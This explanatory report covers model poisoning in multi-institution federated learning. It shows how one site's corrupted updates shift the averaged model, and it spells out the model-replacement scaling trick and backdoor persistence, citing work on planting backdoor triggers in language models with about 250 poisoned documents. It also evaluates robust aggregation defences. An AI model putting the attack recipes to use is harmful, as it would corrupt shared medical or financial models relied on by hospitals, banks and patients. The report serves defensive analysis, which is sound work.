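# Model poisoning in multi-institution federated learning: how one participant's corrupted updates spread and why they are found late

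## How a consortium trains a shared model, and who could corrupt it

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with their owners. Hospitals, banks or drug companies that cannot pool their records because of privacy law or commercial secrecy each train a copy of the model on their own machines. They share only the changes that training made to the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) coined the name for a system of mobile phones, and institutions with scattered records later adopted the method. *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning* (Boutros, 2026) points out that medical records are the classic case, because the records of many patients may be spread across many separate health systems.

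A participant, or site, is an institution that trains the shared model on its own data. It sends the resulting change in parameters, called an update, to the coordinating server, the computer that combines the updates and distributes the model. Every participant receives a model that all the others helped to make, but none can look at the data behind the others' updates. A corrupted update is one that harms the model, whether it was sent on purpose or by mistake, and it affects every participant because they all share the model.

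### Consortia at work in 2026

The Cancer AI Alliance brings together four US cancer centres: Fred Hutch, Dana-Farber, Memorial Sloan Kettering and Johns Hopkins. They are testing their platform on eight pilot projects, Fred Hutch (2026) reports. One aims to predict which patients whose cancer has spread to the bones would benefit most from early radiation. Fred Hutch is also the alliance's coordinating centre, according to TechTarget's *CAIA turns to federated learning, AI agents for cancer research*.

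The US National Cancer Institute (NCI) has its own network, and in 2026 it is funding four centres to combine adapters, which are small add-on sets of parameters, for the medical language model MedGemma. The aim is to match patients to clinical trials. NCI's *Federated Learning* describes a member agreement that the sites have been working on and bylaws that are still in progress.

Drug companies use federated learning to protect trade secrets. Apheris, the firm that runs the network, says five of them jointly refined OpenFold3, a model that predicts molecular structures, on more than 20,000 proprietary structures. Apheris reports in *A new operational standard for industrial federation* that this training took under ten weeks. It also says four companies are now training another model.

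### One round of training

OpenFL is an open-source library for federated learning. Before training starts, the members agree on a plan, which is a text file that fixes the tasks, the settings and the number of rounds. Each site gets a certificate that proves its identity. It also gets the model code in advance, so its security staff can read what will run on their machines. The server can then assign only the tasks in the plan and cannot send a site arbitrary commands (Foley, Sheller and colleagues, *OpenFL*, 2022).

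A round then goes as follows.

1. The server sends the current shared model to the participants.
2. Each participant trains its copy on its own data for an agreed number of passes.
3. Each participant returns its update. (Many systems return the trained parameters instead. This comes to the same thing, since the server knows what it sent out.)
4. The server averages the updates, applies the average to the shared model, and starts the next round with the result.

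In the Cancer AI Alliance's bone project, each centre trains on roughly 70% of its de-identified data and keeps the other 30% to test the model.

In step 2, each site trains the model using ordinary machine learning. The site's software takes a small batch of records, works out how the model's error on them would change if each parameter moved slightly, and shifts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the error. It repeats this over the whole local dataset, often several times. The update is the sum of these shifts.

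Step 4 normally uses federated averaging, the rule that McMahan and colleagues introduced:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i\,\Delta_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{n_i}{n}$$

Here $w_t$ and $w_{t+1}$ are the shared model's parameters at the start and end of round $t$, and $N$ is the number of participants. The update $\Delta_i$ from participant $i$ is its parameters after local training minus $w_t$. Participant $i$ has $n_i$ training records, and $n$ is the total over all participants, so the weights $p_i$ add up to 1. This makes the rule equivalent to the one McMahan and colleagues wrote, which is a weighted average of the trained models themselves.

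Suppose four hospitals hold 4,000, 3,000, 2,000 and 1,000 patient records, so their weights in the average are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If their updates move one parameter by +0.02, +0.01, +0.03 and −0.01, the shared parameter moves by 0.008 + 0.003 + 0.006 − 0.001 = 0.016. The server applies the same formula to every parameter in the model, and the formula includes no check that an update is sensible.

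Some consortia weight every site equally, whatever its size ($p_i = 1/N$). Bujotzek, Akünal and colleagues did so for six German university hospitals in *Real-world federated learning in radiology* (2024), to serve each site's objective equally.

Every round begins with the server sending all participants the same model, because averaging parameters can fail when models start from different ones. McMahan and colleagues trained two models to recognise handwritten digits, each on its own 600 images, and averaged their parameters. The average was bad when the two had started from different random parameters, but did better on the full dataset than either model alone when they had started from the same ones. Since all participants start from the shared model, any change a corrupted update makes to it in one round is in every participant's starting point for the next.

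### Why one member of a consortium counts for so much

Much of the research on federated learning is about phones, and its conclusions do not carry over unchanged to a dozen hospitals. The first four rows below draw on *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019), a survey of the field. The last row is calculated by simple division.

| | Consortium of institutions | System of phones |
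|---|---|---|
| Participants | 2 to 100 | up to 10 billion |
| Taking part in one round | normally all | 50 to 5,000 |
| Rounds that one participant joins | normally every round | probably one |
| Identity | the server knows each by name | no client identifiers |
| Weight of one participant, if all are equal | 1/2 to 1/100, round after round | 1/50 to 1/5,000, probably once |

In a small round, one phone can carry as much weight as a hospital in a consortium of 50. After that round the phone drops out, and thousands of rounds with other phones may follow. The hospital returns in the next round and can push the model the same way again. Avent and colleagues conclude that an attacker who controls a single participant may have an insignificant effect among phones but "could have enormous impact" in a consortium.

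The members of a consortium work under a contract. For *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025) interviewed 21 people who build, run or study federated learning projects. All of them reported legal agreements between members, covering matters such as the training protocol, the data each member must bring, who may use the model, and penalties. Every deployment also relied on one trusted coordinator, usually the member that leads the consortium. *Federated Analysis for Privacy-Preserving Data Sharing* (Casaletto, Bernier and colleagues, 2023) explains that European law requires institutions that jointly decide why and how to process personal data to settle their responsibilities by contract or a similar arrangement.

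A contract gives members enough trust to start and a way to retaliate against one that breaks it, but Kuo and colleagues note that it adds no defence against an attack. They also found that consortia tend to form among institutions of similar size, because members with little data gain the most from the shared model and larger members see that as unfair. Weights based on data size are therefore often close to $1/N$.

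### Who sees what

Patient and customer records stay on the site's own machines. In OpenFL, the server receives the trained parameters and a few summary figures, such as the model's accuracy on local data and the number of local records. The record count is used to calculate $p_i$, and the server cannot verify it. If the consortium adds secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol, the server also cannot inspect individual updates, only their sum.

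Each participant receives the complete shared model in every round, so an attacker at any one site can study it and tailor the next update to it. But participants do not see one another's data. If a site has loaded its images with black and white inverted, an example from Avent and colleagues, neither the server nor the other participants can detect this directly.

### Mistakes, altered data and altered updates

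A site can corrupt the shared model by mistake. A clerk might swap two diagnosis codes, or a preprocessing script might crop the wrong part of a scan. A laboratory might export glucose in millimoles per litre where the plan expects milligrams per decilitre, making every value eighteen times too small. The site then trains as agreed and unknowingly sends a corrupted update. Avent and colleagues judge such failures generally less damaging than attacks but potentially more common. Casaletto and colleagues point to a subtler problem in genetic studies that include too few people of non-European descent, and suggest that this arguably poisons the resulting models against those groups.

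An insider can get a similar result deliberately by tampering with the local data, which is called data poisoning. In the simplest version, label flipping, the insider marks malignant scans as benign, or fraudulent payments as genuine, and lets the normal software train on them. A data manager already has the access this requires. But the harm is limited because unaltered training code still computes the update. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the limit with a function that returns the larger of two numbers. Its gradient, which is used to determine how far each training step changes the model, is always 0 or 1, so false records cannot make it any larger.

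Model poisoning has no such limit, because the attacker alters the local training or the update itself and can write any number into any parameter. This requires control of the training software, the machine, or the connection to the server, which an intruder in a site's systems or an insider with administrator rights could have. The attacker can also adjust the attack from round to round as the shared model changes. A model poisoner could send any update that poisoned data could produce. It is less clear whether poisoned data could produce every update a model poisoner could send. Avent and colleagues conjecture that model poisoning is strictly the stronger attack, though they knew of no formal proof.

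Shejwalkar and colleagues argued that model poisoning is unlikely to be a major risk in a consortium, since contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software. That is reasonable for deliberate attacks by members, but it applies much less to an outsider with a stolen administrator password, and not at all to a mistake such as data recorded in the wrong unit. The same researchers reported that data poisoning had no effect on a consortium's model in their simulations, even under plain averaging. However, their attacks aimed only at lowering overall accuracy, and they simulated 50 participants. With equal weighting, each of those participants contributes 2% of the average, compared with 25% in a consortium of four.

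A bad update reaches the server as a list of numbers that looks similar whatever caused it. For detection, Shejwalkar and colleagues see no difference between a deliberate attempt to wreck accuracy and an arbitrary system failure.

### General damage and backdoors

The effect on the model matters more for detection than the motive does. A corrupted update can make the model worse at everything. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls this availability poisoning and considers it usually detectable, because accuracy and similar measures fall sharply. Shejwalkar and colleagues are less confident. In their example, a model that should reach 85% accuracy reaches only 78% to 82%, and its owners, who have never seen it reach 85%, assume the lower figure is the best available. Unlike a collapse, a loss of a few points shows only against a reliable benchmark, which a consortium training the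 first model of its kind may not have.

A model with a backdoor has normal overall accuracy and produces wrong output only on inputs that the attacker has chosen. In the first published backdoor attack, which NIST dates to 2017, the attackers added a small patch to some of the training images and changed the labels of those images to a class they had chosen. The trained model then assigned any image with the patch to that class. Avent and colleagues describe a backdoor that makes a model classify all green cars as birds without any change to the images. For a bank, the equivalent would be a fraud model that passes every payment with a certain combination of amount and merchant type. The standard accuracy test would not detect this unless the test data happened to include enough such payments.

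Many cases fall between the two. An attacker may want to degrade the model for most participants but spare a few. A site that mislabels one rare tumour type by mistake can also leave the average score intact while making the model wrong for patients with that tumour.

### Honest differences between sites

Corrupted updates are harder to spot because honest updates often differ from one another, as the data vary from site to site (heterogeneity). McMahan and colleagues note that the error a site minimises on its own records can be an arbitrarily bad approximation of the error over all sites' records. Honest training at two sites can therefore move the same parameter in opposite directions.

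Small differences in how hospitals take CT scans can make their data differ. An oncology specialist told Kuo and colleagues that hospitals vary in how many scans they take, which is easy to see, and in how long technicians wait between injections of contrast dye, which is harder to notice. The dye changes how tissue appears in the image, so the same organ can look different at two hospitals that both follow sound procedures. The six German hospitals also used different makes of scanner, and their radiologists differed in whether they outlined diseased tissue by hand or corrected a computer's draft.

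Kuo and colleagues observe that, outside simulations, it is hard to tell whether heterogeneity is causing a model's poor performance or how much harm it does. If one hospital's updates differ from the rest, the cause may be a different injection protocol or a mislabelled archive, but the hospital holds the records the coordinator would need to tell which.

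## Working out how far one corrupted update reaches

The harm a corrupted update does to the shared model depends on the update's size and the weight given to the site that sent it. How long the harm lasts depends on how strongly honest training at the other sites corrects the model.

### One bad update in one round

Take a single parameter and five sites of equal weight. Honest training at four of them produces updates of +0.10, +0.12, +0.08 and +0.10. The fifth site sends −1.00. The server computes

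$$\frac{0.10 + 0.12 + 0.08 + 0.10 - 1.00}{5} = -0.12$$

and lowers the shared parameter by 0.12, although all four honest sites moved it up. Without the fifth site the average would have been +0.10. All five sites, including the one that caused the damage, start the next round from the worse value.

Now suppose the bad site holds 40% of the data and the other four sites hold 15% each. The honest updates contribute 0.15 × (0.10 + 0.12 + 0.08 + 0.10) = 0.06 and the bad one contributes 0.40 × (−1.00) = −0.40, so the parameter falls by 0.34.

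Both results follow from one formula. If $\bar\Delta_h$ is the average of the honest updates, and the bad site has weight $p$ and sends $\Delta_b$, the server's average is

$$\bar\Delta = \bar\Delta_h + p\,(\Delta_b - \bar\Delta_h)$$

The bad update shifts the average by its weight times its distance from the honest average. That distance is 1.10 here, so the shift is 0.22 at a weight of 20% and 0.44 at 40%. A site with 5% of the weight shifts the average by only 0.055, so the parameter still rises, but by 0.045 instead of 0.10. To push the average below zero, that site would have to send an update below −1.90.

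The weight may also be false, since the server cannot verify the record count it is based on. In the earlier example of four hospitals, the smallest held 1,000 of the 10,000 records. If it reported 10,000 records instead of 1,000, its weight would rise from 0.1 to 0.53.

### Replacing the whole model

An attacker who controls the update can do more than push the average in a bad direction. Suppose the attacker wants the next shared model to have parameters $X$. The attacker subtracts the current parameters $w_t$, divides by the site's weight $p$, and sends the result, $(X - w_t)/p$. The server multiplies this by $p$ again, so the scaling cancels:

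$$w_{t+1} = w_t + p\cdot\frac{X - w_t}{p} + \sum_{\text{honest}} p_i\,\Delta_i = X + \sum_{\text{honest}} p_i\,\Delta_i$$

The shared model now differs from $X$ only by the honest sites' contribution. That contribution is large early in training, because all sites are learning the same basic patterns and their updates agree. Later, the updates mostly reflect peculiarities of each site's data and tend to cancel out.

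With five equal sites, an attacker who wants to lower a parameter by 0.50 sends −2.50. The honest updates in the first example add 0.08, so the parameter falls by 0.42. If the model is nearly finished and the honest updates are +0.01, −0.02, +0.01 and 0.00, they cancel out and the parameter falls by the full 0.50. A nearly finished model is therefore the most exposed, and it is also the one the consortium is about to put into use.

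Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) named this attack model replacement in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*. The attacker makes the replacement $X$ by training a copy of the current shared model on a mixture of ordinary and backdoor examples, so $X$ can still perform its normal task as well as the shared model does.

"How To Backdoor Federated Learning" tested its attack on simulated systems of phones. In the image task, 100 participants trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and the server picked ten of them at random in each round. The attacker wanted the model to label cars as birds if they were green, had racing stripes, or stood in front of a striped wall. Only the attacker had training pictures with these features, and never more than 27 of a kind. In the text task, 83,293 Reddit users stood for phones, and 100 of them took part in each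 round. The attacker wanted the model to complete a chosen sentence with a chosen word, such as "delicious" after "pasta from Astoria is".

One attacker took part in one round. Backdoor accuracy (the share of the attacker's chosen inputs on which the model gives the attacker's answer) immediately rose to almost 100% and then gradually declined, while accuracy on the ordinary task did not change. An attacker who only poisoned the local data failed to plant the backdoor in one round, because averaging diluted it. In another test, one update planted ten text backdoors. The model gave the attacker's word at least 90% of the time for each, and its ordinary accuracy fell by less than 1%.

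Bagdasaryan and colleagues also let attackers submit corrupted updates each time the server happened to pick them. In the text task, controlling 8 of some 80,000 participants gave an average backdoor accuracy of 50%. Data poisoning would need far more participants to do as well, 400 according to the paper's introduction or 2.5% (about 2,000) according to its results section.

Each update in these experiments carried a weight of about 1%, so the attacker had to multiply the corrupted update by 100. In a consortium of five equal sites, a factor of 5 is enough, and a member with 5% of the weight needs a factor of 20. A smaller factor leaves the update closer in size to honest ones. Attackers can also get an update past screening by shaping it to resemble honest ones.

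*Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues, 2026) describes model replacement as less realistic in practice, because an attacker typically needs high-privilege access to carry it out unnoticed. Mathematically, though, the attack requires control of only one site's update, which an administrator at that site already has. Whether anyone notices depends on whether the server checks the size of the updates it receives.

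### A small push in every round

A member of a consortium takes part in every round, so it can also do lasting harm with updates of ordinary size. A simple model shows how much. Let $w^*$ be the value that honest training would settle on, and let each honest site close a fraction $k$ of the remaining gap in every round, so that its update is $k(w^* - w_t)$. The bad site, with weight $p$, sends the same push $b$ each time. The offset $e_t = w_t - w^*$ then changes as follows:

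$$e_{t+1} = \bigl[1 - (1-p)k\bigr]\,e_t + p\,b$$

The further the parameter drifts, the harder the honest sites pull it back. The drift ends when the pull $(1-p)k\,e$ equals the push $p\,b$, which leaves a lasting offset of

$$e_\infty = \frac{p\,b}{(1-p)\,k}$$

The offset shrinks once the corrupted updates stop, whether the site returns to honest training or the consortium removes it and rescales the other weights. Every remaining update then pulls the model towards $w^*$ with strength $k$, so after $s$ rounds a fraction $(1-k)^s$ of the offset is left.

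The table applies these formulas to a push of −0.10, which is no larger than the honest updates in the first example.

| Honest pull $k$ | Lasting offset, site with 20% of the weight | Lasting offset, site with 5% of the weight | Rounds until the offset halves after the push stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.05 | −0.01 | 1 |
| 0.1 | −0.25 | −0.05 | 7 |
| 0.01 | −2.50 | −0.53 | 69 |

How far a corrupted update reaches depends more on how strongly the honest sites' training corrects it than on its weight in the average. Every site's data will correct an error in parameters that affect the output on most inputs. The correction is weak for parameters that matter only on rare inputs, which are the ones a backdoor uses. In the text model of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, 94% of the parameters describe individual words, and a participant's training changes only those for words that occur in its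 own data. If no other participant's users write about pasta from Astoria, honest training hardly changes the parameters behind a backdoor triggered by that phrase.

A constant push describes a deliberate attacker. A site with mislabelled records instead pulls the parameter towards a wrong value and stops pulling once the parameter reaches it. If that value lies a distance $d$ from the right one, and all sites pull equally hard, the shared parameter settles at an offset of $p\,d$. For example, a site with 20% of the weight moves the parameter a fifth of the way to its own wrong value.

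This limit disappears when the other sites have no relevant cases. If one hospital holds all the examples of a rare tumour and has mislabelled them, no other site's updates correct the error, and over enough rounds the model learns it in full. A neural network's parameters interact and do not follow such a simple rule, but this sketch explains much of what experimenters have observed.

### How long backdoors last

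Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained the text model for 10,000 rounds and had one attacker plant a backdoor in a single round, which varied between runs. Backdoors from the earliest rounds disappeared quickly, but those planted after round 1,000 tended to last a long time. The model was therefore vulnerable to long-lasting backdoors for about 90% of training.

Backdoors that resembled honest participants' data faded faster. The striped-wall backdoor lasted longer than the green-car one. Sentences that people often write made poor triggers, though even one of those worked for more than 20 rounds. In the image task, backdoor accuracy dropped soon after the attack, then rose again without further action by the attacker. A consortium that tests the model only once, right after a suspicious round, could therefore miss the backdoor.

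Later work measures a backdoor's durability as a lifespan. *Chameleon* (2023) measures it from the round in which the attacker stops, using a threshold for backdoor accuracy, and the result depends heavily on the threshold. *STAIN-FL* (2026) reports how many rounds after the attack had backdoor accuracy above each of four thresholds. The ranges of these counts cover all its configurations, and the rounds need not be consecutive.

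| Backdoor accuracy of at least | Rounds after the attack |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 10 |
| 40% | 13 to 27 |
| 30% | 110 to 170 |
| 25% | 272 to 387 |

The backdoor soon works less than half the time, but it still works one time in four for hundreds of rounds. If the model screens a bank's payments, a backdoor that lets through one fraudulent payment in four is still useful to an attacker.

Some backdoors hardly fade after the attackers leave. *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) reports an experiment in which attackers took part for 400 rounds and then left. Two older kinds of backdoor declined gradually. A new kind, which adjusts its trigger during training to keep the backdoor separate from the main task, remained stable for more than 1,000 rounds of honest training. It was designed to last, so the result describes a skilled attack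 rather than a typical accident.

Wehbi and colleagues note that a lone attacker's backdoor may gradually vanish from the model. But an attacker in a consortium can renew it every round, which keeps the offset at the level given by the formula.

Fading also requires further honest training. When a consortium stops training and deploys a fixed copy of the model, that copy keeps any backdoor it has. If an attacker waits until the last round, no honest rounds follow to weaken the backdoor.

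### Whether 250 poisoned samples are enough

Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) write in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise a medical model, however large the dataset is. They apply this to a federation of 50 institutions that contribute 20,000 samples each. If one institution adds 250 poisoned samples, these make up 0.025% of the total. Abtahi and colleagues think this share is too small for statistical checks to detect but large enough to create a backdoor.

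The best evidence that an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned samples comes from language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random into the training text. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, and the attack succeeded if the finished model produced gibberish after the phrase.

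The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents. It worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned a finished model. The number of poisoned examples determined whether the attack succeeded, and raising the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

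None of these experiments involved federated learning. In central training, each batch with a poisoned document changes the model directly and at full strength. In a consortium, all the poisoned samples are at one site and affect the shared model only through that site's update, which the server multiplies by $p$. Souly and colleagues also found that continued training on clean data slowly weakens a backdoor, and the consortium's other sites provide such training in every round.

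The simple model above illustrates the effect of a site's weight, assuming that no honest site has data bearing on the trigger and that local training at the bad site closes half the gap to a full backdoor in each round. With 20% of the weight, the site closes 10% of the remaining gap per round and more than 99% of the original gap after 50 rounds. With 2% of the weight, as in the federation of 50 institutions, it closes 1% per round and about 39% in total over the same period. If honest training reversed even 1% of the distance covered each round, the site with 2% of the weight would never get much past halfway. These percentages measure distance in parameters, not success rates, but they show why the same 250 samples could be enough in a small consortium and too few in a large one.

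Results from Bagdasaryan and colleagues also suggest that no fixed number applies in federated training. In their image task, attackers using data poisoning had to control 20% of the participants to match what model replacement achieved with 1%.

Abtahi and colleagues list one federated result, from a simulation in which each participant had 10,000 samples. Poisoning 250 samples at a single malicious participant gave a success rate of at least 60%. The entry gives neither the number of participants nor the number of rounds, so a consortium cannot tell whether its own members carry more weight than that attacker did. Abtahi and colleagues describe their hospital scenarios as projections, not documented incidents. A consortium should treat a few hundred bad records at one site as a plausible danger, but nobody has shown that 250 is the right number for federated training.

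### Whether cheap defences already suffice

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue, by contrast, that researchers have exaggerated the danger by assuming attackers who control 20% to 50% of participants. To control 25% of an application's billion installations, an attacker would have to break into 250 million phones. They consider 0.1% of participants a realistic upper limit for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning, which requires deeper access to each device.

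Within those limits, Shejwalkar and colleagues found that defenses needing little computation were enough, such as capping the size of each update (norm clipping). With this cap or another robust rule for combining updates, the strongest attacks they could devise lowered the shared model's accuracy by at most one percentage point. At ten times the realistic level of data poisoning, the loss was still below one point in most settings. They also found that limiting how much data each phone may contribute worked well against data poisoning.

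The main reason for this robustness is that the server rarely picks a compromised phone. In Shejwalkar and colleagues' largest simulation, it chose 50 of 34,000 participants per round. If 0.01% of them are compromised, about one round in 200 includes an attacker, whereas a corrupted member of a consortium takes part in every round. Shejwalkar and colleagues also observe that under plain averaging, model poisoning prevents any further learning as soon as the server selects one compromised participant.

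A member's 5% share of the weight is 50 times their limit for data poisoning and 500 times their limit for model poisoning. Their closest tests had compromised phones at 1%, where the defences held, and at 10%, where attacks succeeded despite the cap on update size. Neither test shows what would happen in a consortium where one compromised member with 5% of the weight takes part in every round.

For institutions, they tested only data poisoning, and in the most concentrated version all the poisoned records were at one of the 50 sites. They left out model poisoning because they assumed an attacker would have to break into a bank or hospital and stay there for a long time, whereas ordinary data breaches are brief and steal information without changing any systems. But model replacement needs only one round, so an intruder who controls a site's training software for an afternoon near the end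 of training could do it.

Their results do not cover backdoors either. In an appendix, they acknowledge that simple label flipping can insert a backdoor even into a system with state-of-the-art defences, although the same method does not affect overall accuracy in an undefended one.

So the finding that production systems are robust applies to federations of phones and to attacks on general accuracy, but not to a consortium in which one member is 5% of the federation. A cap on update size would help there, because it blocks the very large updates that model replacement needs. An attacker can still send a small corrupted update under the cap every round, and the effects add up where honest members' updates do little to counteract them.

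### Medical models in 2026

Fime, Samiha and colleagues (2026), in *Secure yet fragile*, trained medical image models in a simulated federation of five participants, a realistic size for a hospital consortium. They started from CLIP, a model that links images to text, and trained only its final classification layer for 50 rounds. The tasks were to recognise types of bowel tissue, organs in CT scans and kidney cells.

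For most of their results, they altered images slightly after training instead of corrupting updates during it, then measured how often the model made mistakes. These tests show how easily someone can fool the finished model, but provide little evidence about how one site's update affects the others.

One experiment included a backdoor planted during training. The study's general threat model assumes one compromised participant out of five, but the backdoor results do not include the number of compromised participants. The table shows the outcome under federated averaging.

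| Task | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy on normal images after the attack | Attack success on images with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organs in CT scans | 90.1% | 33.2% | 70.8% |
| Bowel tissue | 84.7% | 18.7% | 99.9% |
| Kidney cells | 59.0% | 32.1% | 100.0% |

For federated averaging, the experiment is better evidence of general damage than of a hidden backdoor. Accuracy on bowel tissue dropped from 85% to 19%, which any hospital would notice. A model that gives the attacker's answer for every image, with or without the trigger, would also score 100% in the last column. The kidney figures fit that explanation, since a different training method produced exactly the same accuracy and the same 100% success rate.

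The hidden kind appeared under FedProx, a variant in which each site's training penalises differences between its local model and the shared one. At the weakest of three attack settings, accuracy on kidney cells was 46.0% without the attack and 45.0% after it, but the model gave the attacker's answer on 99.8% of images with the trigger. A hospital that tested the model only on normal images would have seen accuracy fall by one percentage point.

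## Choosing a combining rule that limits each participant

Under federated averaging, a corrupted update shifts the shared model by the site's weight times the update's distance from the honest average, and nothing limits that distance. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that no choice of nonzero weights fixes this. To protect itself, a consortium needs a rule that treats extreme updates differently from ordinary ones. Researchers call this robust aggregation, and they call a participant Byzantine if it might send anything, through malice or malfunction.

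### Five updates under four rules

Take the five equal sites from before, whose updates to one parameter are −1.00, 0.08, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.12, with an average of −0.12.

Norm clipping keeps the average but first caps the size of each update. The size is the norm $\|\Delta_i\|$, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all parameters. With a cap of $M$, the server replaces each update by

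$$\Delta_i' = \frac{\Delta_i}{\max(1,\ \|\Delta_i\|/M)}$$

Updates smaller than the cap $M$ pass unchanged, and larger ones shrink to size $M$ without changing direction. For a single parameter, an update's size is its absolute value. A cap of 0.15 turns −1.00 into −0.15, and the average becomes 0.05. With a cap of 0.50, the average is −0.02, which still has the wrong sign, so the protection depends on setting the cap close to the size of honest updates.

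Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed two rules that work on one parameter at a time. The coordinate-wise median sorts the sites' values for that parameter and takes the middle one, here 0.10. The bad site could send minus one million and the result would be the same. The trimmed mean drops a fraction $\beta$ of the values at each end and averages the set $U$ that remains:

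$$\frac{1}{(1-2\beta)N}\sum_{i\in U}\Delta_i$$

With $\beta = 0.2$, the trimmed mean drops −1.00 and 0.12 and averages the other three values, which gives 0.093. Whatever the bad site sends, the result stays between 0.093 and 0.107. Both rules need an honest majority, so it takes at least three participants to tolerate one bad one.

Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, compares whole updates and adopts one of them. If the consortium wants to tolerate $f$ bad participants out of $N$, each update gets a score:

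$$s(i) = \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{nearest } N-f-2} \|\Delta_i - \Delta_j\|^2$$

Krum scores each update by adding up the squared distances to its nearest neighbours, and it returns the update with the lowest score. With five sites and $f = 1$, it uses the two nearest neighbours. The score is 2.3764 for the update of −1.00, 0.0008 for 0.08 and for 0.12, and 0.0004 for each 0.10, so Krum returns 0.10.

Krum's guarantee requires $N \geq 2f + 3$, so tolerating one bad participant takes at least five in total. It also limits how much honest updates can vary. With $N = 5$ and $f = 1$, the formula by Blanchard and colleagues requires an honest update's typical distance from the true gradient to be below about 24% of that gradient's length. The proof also assumes that honest updates are independent draws from one distribution, as if all sites had the same kind of patients. Few groups of hospitals would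 meet either condition on the updates.

Two variants of Krum, Multi-Krum and Bulyan, use more of the updates. Multi-Krum averages the $m$ updates with the lowest scores, often with $m = N - f$. In the example, it averages the four honest updates and returns 0.10. Practitioners have long preferred it to Krum because it performs better, but Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues first proved it robust only in 2026, in *Byzantine Machine Learning*. Their bounds on its error are never worse than Krum's. Bulyan selects updates with Krum and then applies a trimmed mean to them. It needs $4f + 3$ participants, so tolerating one corrupted participant requires seven in total.

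The median and the trimmed mean, as Yin and colleagues define them, count every site once, however much data it has. Other rules, such as the geometric median, accept weights. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (2026) defines the geometric median as the point with the smallest weighted sum of distances to all the updates. For a single parameter and equal weights, it is the ordinary median. Weights are risky because a site with more than half of the total weight determines the result alone. In the earlier example of four hospitals, the smallest could raise its weight to 0.53 by overstating its record count, and a weighted median would then return its update unchanged.

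### With only four participants

In a consortium of four, some of these rules become equivalent or lose their guarantee. The median of four values is the average of the middle two, and a trimmed mean that drops one value at each end averages the same two. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) compared the rules with four participants and reported nearly identical results for the median and the trimmed mean.

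Krum still runs with four participants, but each score then depends on a single neighbour. A bad site can exploit this by sending a near-copy of the most unusual honest update. The two are then each other's nearest neighbours, and Krum picks one of them.

A small change to Krum lowers the minimum to three. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) and *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) make this change by counting one more neighbour in each score, and their versions tolerate any minority of bad participants. The guarantee is loose, though. In *Fixing by Mixing*, the squared distance between the result and the honest average is at most $6\,(1 + f/(N-2f))$ times the variance of the honest updates. With four participants, one of them bad, that factor is 9, so the guarantee allows the result to be up to three times as far from the honest average as a typical honest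 update.

### Honest sites that the rules ignore

Suppose no site is corrupted, but three of five hospitals use one injection protocol and send +0.10 for a parameter, while two use another and send −0.10. The average is +0.02, but the median is +0.10, so the two hospitals have no influence on this parameter. If only one hospital treats a rare tumour, a model trained with the median may never learn to recognise it, because the other four hospitals send updates near zero and the median is therefore near zero too.

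Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, measured this loss with no attacker present. They used images of handwritten digits, with some digits much rarer than others, and compared two ways of dividing the images among 20 participants. The table shows test accuracy.

| Rule | Every participant has similar data | Participants have different digits |
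|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| Krum | 98.0% | 89.9% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 97.7% | 80.4% |
| Geometric median | 98.6% | 82.6% |

Models trained with the robust rules learned only the two or three most common digits. A consortium that looked only at overall accuracy might accept a loss of ten points without noticing that the model had not learned some categories.

An attacker can make this worse without sending anything abnormal. In the mimic attack, 5 of 25 participants copied the updates of one honest participant, which gave that participant's data too much influence. Krum's accuracy fell to 37% and the median's to 64%, while plain averaging stayed at 93%. Screening each update individually could not have caught the copies by their content, because each was identical to an honest update.

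### The error that no rule can remove

Better rules reduce this error but cannot eliminate it. Suppose the data at four sites give a value of 0 for some parameter, and the fifth site's updates pull it towards 1. The right value is 0 if the fifth site is corrupted, but 0.2, the average over all five, if it is honest and has unusual patients. The server receives the same updates in both cases, so any rule gives the same value, which is wrong by at least 0.1 in one of them.

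Karimireddy and colleagues proved a general version. For any training method, there are cases in which the final model satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla f\|^2 \;\geq\; \Omega(\delta\,\zeta^2)$$

Here $\nabla f$ is the gradient of the honest sites' average error, which would be zero at the best model, and $\delta$ is the share of participants that may be corrupted. Heterogeneity is measured by $\zeta^2$, the average squared distance between one honest site's gradient and the average gradient. The symbol $\Omega$ hides a constant factor. The bound does not depend on the number of rounds, so more training does not lower it.

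The result by Yin and colleagues looks more hopeful because they assumed that all sites draw their data from the same source. In that case, the damage a corrupted minority of sites can do shrinks as each site collects more records. When sites draw from different sources, more records make each site's estimate more precise, but the estimates still differ.

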